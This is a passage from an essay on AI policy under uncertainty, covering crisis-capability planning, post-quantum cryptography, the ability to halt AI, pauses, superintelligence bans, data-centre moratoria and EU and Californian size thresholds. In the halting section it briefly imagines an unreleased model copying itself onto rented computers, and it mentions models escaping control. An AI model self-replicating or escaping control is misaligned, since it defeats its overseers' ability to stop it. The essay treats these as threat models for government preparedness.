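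The last step doesn't require any probabilities. A cautious government could count a capability only where it helps without doing severe harm, while another could count only capabilities that would change the course of the crisis. Mengesha and colleagues rated 13 of the 65 capabilities in a pilot. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked at or near the top under every rule except the one that counted only decisive capabilities. Under that rule, mobilising institutions qualified in 4 per cent of scenarios and containing deployed AI systems in 32 per cent.

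The pilot also suggested that governments can't leave much to improvisation. Only one of the 13 capabilities was usually available without preparation, and some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 at once. Governments could follow two of the resulting recommendations at almost no cost, by deciding in advance which agency leads in each kind of crisis and checking that it already has working contacts with AI companies and foreign regulators.

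At most two people rated each capability, so the ranking is weak evidence. The choice of crises matters more for the disruption argument. The planners preferred crises with a clear trigger or tangible harm, which leaves out most of the slow decline that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and their colleagues describe. The raters found no indispensable capability for one scenario, about winning a race to build AGI, perhaps because an emergency response can't solve that kind of problem.

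Capability-based planning draws on robust decision making and, like it, uses many threat models rather than none. Its defenders hope that the capabilities it selects will also help in crises nobody listed, but Britain's influenza plans show that preparations for one crisis don't always help in another. One could test this by using three of the four kinds of crisis to select capabilities and then checking how well they work in the fourth.

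### Encryption built for a different attacker

Preparations carried over much better in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments private. A widely used method, RSA, relies on the fact that multiplying two prime numbers is easy but recovering them from the product is hard. Calculating 53 × 61 = 3,233 is quicker than finding the two factors of 3,233, and with numbers hundreds of digits long, no ordinary computer can find the factors using known methods. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer, which exploits the physics of very small particles, could find them quickly. Nobody had built such a machine when the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began a public search in 2016 for replacements based on other mathematical problems. It published the first three standards in 2024.

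The old methods then turned out to be vulnerable to AI as well. In a joint statement with OpenAI in December 2026, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased AI models. They did not name the algorithms. The weaknesses do not affect NIST's new standards, which rely on different mathematics. A precaution against quantum computers thus gave people an alternative when a different threat appeared.

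This partly supports the disruption argument. The cryptographers did not have to predict who or what would break the old methods, because the replacement removes a weak point that any attacker could use. But they knew what they were protecting, and they knew the protection would fail if someone solved the underlying mathematical problem. They also had a very specific threat model in Shor's algorithm, and governments would probably not have paid for the search without it. The case shows that a precaution can be useful beyond its threat model, but it doesn't show that people can design a precaution without one.

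Luck may have played a part too. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how researchers used an AI model to weaken HAWK, a digital signature method also designed to resist quantum computers. The attack did no damage because no working system used HAWK, but it shows that a method built to resist quantum computers won't necessarily resist AI. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thinks AI became good at breaking codes at an almost ideal time, because the world is already replacing its old methods and can still test the new ones, unless AI undermines all the hard mathematical problems that cryptography relies on at once.

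Using an old and a new method together gives some protection if one of them fails. If an attacker has to break both, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of failing, the chance that both fail is 1 per cent. But if the same discovery would break both, the chance stays close to 10 per cent.

A standard also protects nobody until people use it. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish switching to post-quantum cryptography several years from now but have moved the date up to the first half of 2027. Eight large technology companies supported a faster switch in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). Rushing is also risky, since hurried patching contributed to at least one of the November 2026 outages. It would have been safer to switch earlier and more slowly.

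The same problem may arise with AI itself. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) warns that companies are making AI integral to American power, transport and other essential services faster than anyone can protect against the risks. A hospital that keeps a manual procedure from the start pays only to maintain it, whereas one that drops it must hire and train people before it can go back.

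### The ability to halt

Adding a switch that can stop an AI system takes away almost none of the system's benefits while it runs. The switch is useful against faults, attacks and misbehaviour, provided the harm ends when the system stops. But someone needs the power and knowledge to use it. Mengesha and colleagues imagine an unreleased model that copies itself onto rented computers. A government would have to know who would detect this, which agency would take charge, and whether it could legally order the computers' owners to shut them down.

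In their pilot, only the existential scenarios required the ability to contain computing power, models, deployed systems or infrastructure, and no other kind of capability was unique to those scenarios. The ability to halt AI is therefore a kind of insurance against the worst cases. It can't recall a model that people have already downloaded, and it won't help much if stopping the system is itself a disaster. Officials would hesitate to stop an AI that dispatches ambulances if no human dispatchers were left, so the ability to halt depends on having a fallback.

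The switch can also be misused. An attacker who took control of it could stop every hospital's AI at once, and a government could use it against a newspaper or an opposition party. Requiring a court or a second agency to approve its use makes abuse harder, but approval takes time, which may be short in a crisis.

Some companies have committed in advance to take a specified measure if a model can do a specified dangerous thing. Mengesha and colleagues call these "if-then commitments". They spare a company from having to predict when a danger will arrive, but it still has to predict what the danger will be.

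### What a slower pace would do

The best general argument for slowing AI down is that it would help against every threat that grows with speed, including those nobody has thought of. Assume again that AI's abilities double every four months, and that society needs three responses to the dangers they bring:

| Response | Time it takes | Growth in abilities before it is ready, doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 8 months |
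|---|---|---|---|
| Updating a hospital's software | 8 months | 4-fold | 2-fold |
| Passing a law | 2 years | 64-fold | 8-fold |
| Training specialists | 5 years | 33,000-fold | 180-fold |

The figures are invented, but people are less far behind in every row at half the speed. A legislator can see this without knowing which response will matter. Drivers slow down in fog for the same reason, even though they don't know what they might hit.

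The argument assumes that people would use the extra time. In his July 2026 essay *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak doubts that they would. Governments responded to Covid within weeks but have taken decades to respond to climate change, which is gradual and politically contested, and he fears that AI may be more like climate change. If each response took twice as long because people felt less urgency, abilities would again grow 4-fold, 64-fold and 33,000-fold before the responses were ready. Barak is more persuaded by the argument that a pause would let AI safety research catch up.

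He also points out that "pausing AI" could mean stopping the training of new models, the improvement of current ones, some or all research, the spread of AI to new users, or the operation of models already in use. A pause on new models would not help a school struggling with one already released, and companies might compete harder to sell existing models while the pause lasted. The member of parliament may therefore have been wrong to vote for a year's delay on more capable models, rather than on something else, because schools and courts had not adapted.

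Slowing AI development would hardly reduce some threats. Gradual disempowerment, for example, could happen over thirty years instead of ten. A slower pace would also delay whatever helps people defend themselves. If attackers and defenders rely on the same models, slowing both may not change the balance between them.

### The case against broad restraint

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should choose policies that help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind them prove false. By that standard, they reject what they call nonproliferation, meaning policies that limit how many people or organisations can obtain powerful AI. Examples include licences for developers and bans on models that anyone can download.

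They argue first that nobody could enforce such limits for long. The knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread and training costs keep falling, so enforcement would have to become increasingly intrusive. Their second argument concerns the disruption argument's third premise. If only a few companies may build powerful AI, more services will depend on the same few models, and one flaw will affect all of those services. Computer worms spread widely in the 2000s because so many people used Microsoft Windows. A precaution against disruption could therefore make society more tightly coupled.

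Limits may also take AI away from people who use it for defence. Someone sending fraudulent emails asks a model only to write a persuasive message, and an honest salesperson might make the same request. Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore put more effort into email filters, secure browsers and staff training than into preventing the model from writing persuasively. These defences also work against human fraudsters, and nobody needs to know whether an AI wrote the message.

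Their alternative is resilience, by which they mean acting before harm occurs to limit the damage when it does. It includes support for a free press and a fair labour market, more technical expertise in government, and early warning systems. They expect people with very different views of AI to agree on these. They are more cautious about other policies, such as encouraging competition and the open release of models, because these would make a superintelligent AI harder to control if one ever appeared. They still recommend these policies, but want governments to be ready to change course.

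These are good objections to restrictions that exempt a favoured few, but they apply less to a slower pace for everyone. A tax on all large training runs, for example, need not reduce the number of companies much, though it could if only the richest could afford it. The authors have since moved closer to accepting this distinction. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) concede that slowing the pace of change can provide valuable time. They object to treating preservation of the status quo as a goal in itself, as in resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. They still call resilience the most neglected defence.

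Resilience works best if failures come one at a time, so that people can contain each one and prepare for the next. Kapoor and colleagues expect this because they still think that people and organisations will set the pace, but that is also a forecast. If a catastrophe came suddenly and everywhere, backup systems and a free press would do little to stop it. Someone who distrusts all forecasts can't rely on resilience alone, or on a ban, because both depend on a forecast.

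Barak shows how precautions can conflict. Fear of misuse or loss of control leads people to restrict access to AI, whereas fear of concentrated power leads them to widen it. In his example of how restraint could end badly, an alarmed American government withdraws new models from general use after a serious but not catastrophic attack. AI companies and security agencies keep the best models for themselves, rumours spread about what these can do, and China begins a secret programme of its own. Each side then fears the other, and one strikes first while it believes it has an advantage.

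This is partly why he prefers narrow restrictions on measurable risks. But he thinks that if the transition goes badly, the most likely cause is a "hot mess", in which many moderate problems combine and no single one is to blame. Narrow restrictions could miss this, because each problem might look tolerable when measured alone. His answer includes stronger defences and wider sharing of AI's economic benefits, as Narayanan and Kapoor's does. His scenario therefore supports general precautions, even though he opposes broad restrictions.

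### Rivals and stored-up computing power

When a country restrains its own AI developers, foreign developers can continue. If its companies are six months ahead and it pauses for a year, they will be six months behind when they resume, unless their rivals had been copying their models and slow down too. A pause shorter than the lead gives up only part of it, which may be worthwhile for a few months of safety research. A long pause needs an agreement with other countries, and Barak warns that compliance would be difficult to check because developers can disguise training a new model as ordinary use of an old one. Inspections thorough enough to prevent this could themselves concentrate power.

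Anthropic and OpenAI cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser when they defended their research on breaking codes. She argues that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. Both companies have an interest in this conclusion, but it is plausible for mathematics, since the weaknesses in the codes were always there for anyone to find. It is less clear for discoveries that only the largest models can make, because few countries could repeat them soon.

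Rivalry weakens the precautions near the bottom of the ranking far more than those near the top. An organisation that adopts the new encryption is safer from the known weaknesses wherever the attacker lives, and it doesn't have to trust another government or inspect that government's computers.

Bostrom's worry about chips that accumulate during a pause applies even without rivals. If the supply of chips triples each year and nobody trains larger models for two years, developers will have nine times as much computing power when the pause ends. They could then make in one step the progress that would otherwise have taken two. People who feared the speed of change would face a bigger jump than the one they had postponed, with no intermediate models to learn from. Better methods can also accumulate during a pause if research continues.

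This objection is strong against a training pause that lets chip production continue and then ends all at once. It is weaker against a lasting limit on growth, or a pause that ends in stages, with a cap that rises by a fixed amount every few months. Halting construction of new computing facilities would also partly address it, though companies could still build abroad or stockpile chips.

### A ban until developers show that it is safe

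In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from technology, published a *Statement on Superintelligence*. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms all people at nearly every intellectual task, until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and controllably. Its signatories include the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

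The statement puts the burden of proof on developers, just as Norman, Read and colleagues put it on those who deny that emissions are dangerous. It lists feared outcomes, including economic obsolescence, loss of freedom and human extinction, without explaining how any of them would happen. Its reasons are therefore more specific than size and speed but less specific than a threat model. They are closest to the strong version of Ngo's argument, that people should expect to lose control to something much more intelligent than they are.

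A ban limited to superintelligence would give up far less than a ban on all AI. The signatories accept that less powerful AI tools may bring great benefits to health and prosperity, and the ban would sacrifice little wherever those tools can do the job well enough without superintelligence.

Enforcement is harder to settle, because nobody can tell from a half-trained model whether it will be superintelligent. Regulators would need a substitute measure, such as computing power, and would have to stop some systems that would never have become superintelligent. Scientists may also need to study something close to superintelligence before they can agree that it is safe. If Bostrom is right that safety research advances fastest once a real system exists, the ban could prevent or greatly delay the agreement that is its own first condition.

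Narayanan and Kapoor would put the burden of proof on those who want restrictions, because they hold that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. The signatories could answer that building a superintelligence also imposes something on people who reasonably object to it. The statement's condition about public support partly answers both objections, since it would make a vote or something like it part of the proof. But most of the people affected live outside the few countries where developers work, and the statement doesn't specify how anyone would measure their consent.

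### Why people oppose data centres

The costly precaution with the most visible public support is a halt to new data centres, which house the computers that run AI. CNBC counted 41 local measures in 10 American states in November 2026, according to *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, 2026). *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) found that the industry won only one, in Harwood, North Dakota, and that 77 per cent of voters opposed development. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) counts 13 states and adds that the incoming governors of Georgia and Maine have called for statewide pauses.

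Few of these voters seem to have been making the disruption argument. An organiser in northern Florida told Mahoney that utility bills and data centres came up almost every time he asked people about their problems. Other complaints were about water and air pollution. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) mentions electricity costs, local control and the rapid expansion of AI infrastructure, the last of which comes closer to an argument from speed.

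The national campaign gives a mixture of reasons. Sanders's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* begins with experts' warnings of catastrophe and would stop construction until Congress protects the public from "the dangers of artificial intelligence". Senator Sanders's office explains in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* that the bill would slow AI down to give democracy a chance to catch up, which is almost exactly the disruption argument's second premise. In a statement from her office, Representative Ocasio-Cortez, the bill's sponsor in the House, refers to an "existential harm" to society. But when House Democrats urged Congress on 17 November to pass the bill, Representative Chellie Pingree spoke of energy prices, the electricity grid, and air and water, according to Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026).

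| Who wants a halt | Main stated reasons | Scale or named harms? |
|---|---|---|
| Local voters | Bills, water, air pollution | Named harms |
| House Democrats in November 2026 | Energy prices, the grid, pollution | Mostly named harms |
| The federal bill and its sponsors | Catastrophe; democracy has to catch up | Mostly scale and speed |
| Rachel Carson Council | Nobody understands the full consequences; then bills, water and fossil fuels | Both |

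The Rachel Carson Council, an environmental group, opens its appeal *Tell Congress to Pause Reckless AI Data Center Expansion* with the general principle that people should pause when they don't understand a new technology's full consequences. But the appeal then turns immediately to harms that people understand well.

The reasons matter because they call for different measures. Someone worried about electricity prices could support the bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in February 2026, which would make data centres provide their own power. Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026) reports that Hawley, a Republican, now also wants a moratorium. A separate power supply would do nothing for someone who thinks AI is changing society too fast. A local ban would fully protect a town from data centre noise, but it would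 do little for that person because the company can build in the next town.

A national moratorium would slow the growth of American computing power, so it at least targets the pace of AI. It might also worsen inequality. In Barak's example of a "hot mess", slower construction causes a shortage of computing power, and companies reserve what they have for their most profitable customers. Voters who only wanted lower bills would have helped cause this without deciding whether AI should slow down.

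### Size as a legal trigger

The European Union's AI Act already uses scale in a way that doesn't require a threat model at the start. A general-purpose model counts as posing a "systemic risk" by default if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Ten thousand chips that each perform 400 trillion useful operations a second would reach that number in about 29 days. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can add models trained with fewer operations, for instance because they have many business users.

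Under the Act's definition, a risk can also be systemic because of the model's reach in the European market, or because of foreseeable harm to health, safety, rights or society as a whole. No other major law comes closer to regulating AI for its size alone.

A developer whose model crosses the threshold can go ahead with it, but has to test it, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. A voluntary code of practice, which companies can use to show compliance, names four risks they must examine: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. It asks them to write scenarios for each. The model's size therefore determines whether its developer has to produce a threat model, which then guides the precautions.

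California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, also uses size to determine who must comply. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold, and places its heaviest duties on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. They must publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and report critical safety incidents to the state.

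SB 53 defines catastrophe much more narrowly than the European law defines systemic risk. A single incident has to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property. It also has to involve a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. Twenty incidents that each killed 40 people would not count, although 800 people would have died. The slow loss of resilience that Kasirzadeh describes would not count either.

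| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Size that triggers the duties | 10²⁵ operations, or designation by the Commission | 10²⁶ operations; more duties above $500 million in revenue |
| What counts as the danger | Wide reach, or foreseeable harm to health, safety, rights or society | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from one incident of a listed kind |
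| What developers must do | Test, assess and reduce risks, report incidents | Publish their safety plans, report incidents |

The European duties for large general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Act gave the Commission power to enforce them from August 2026. According to Mengesha and colleagues, SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and a similar New York law, the RAISE Act, will apply from January 2027.

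The European definition can cover dangers that nobody foresaw, but a company may struggle to know when it has done enough. The Californian definition is easier to apply but covers fewer dangers. Neither law requires developers to stop because a model is large.
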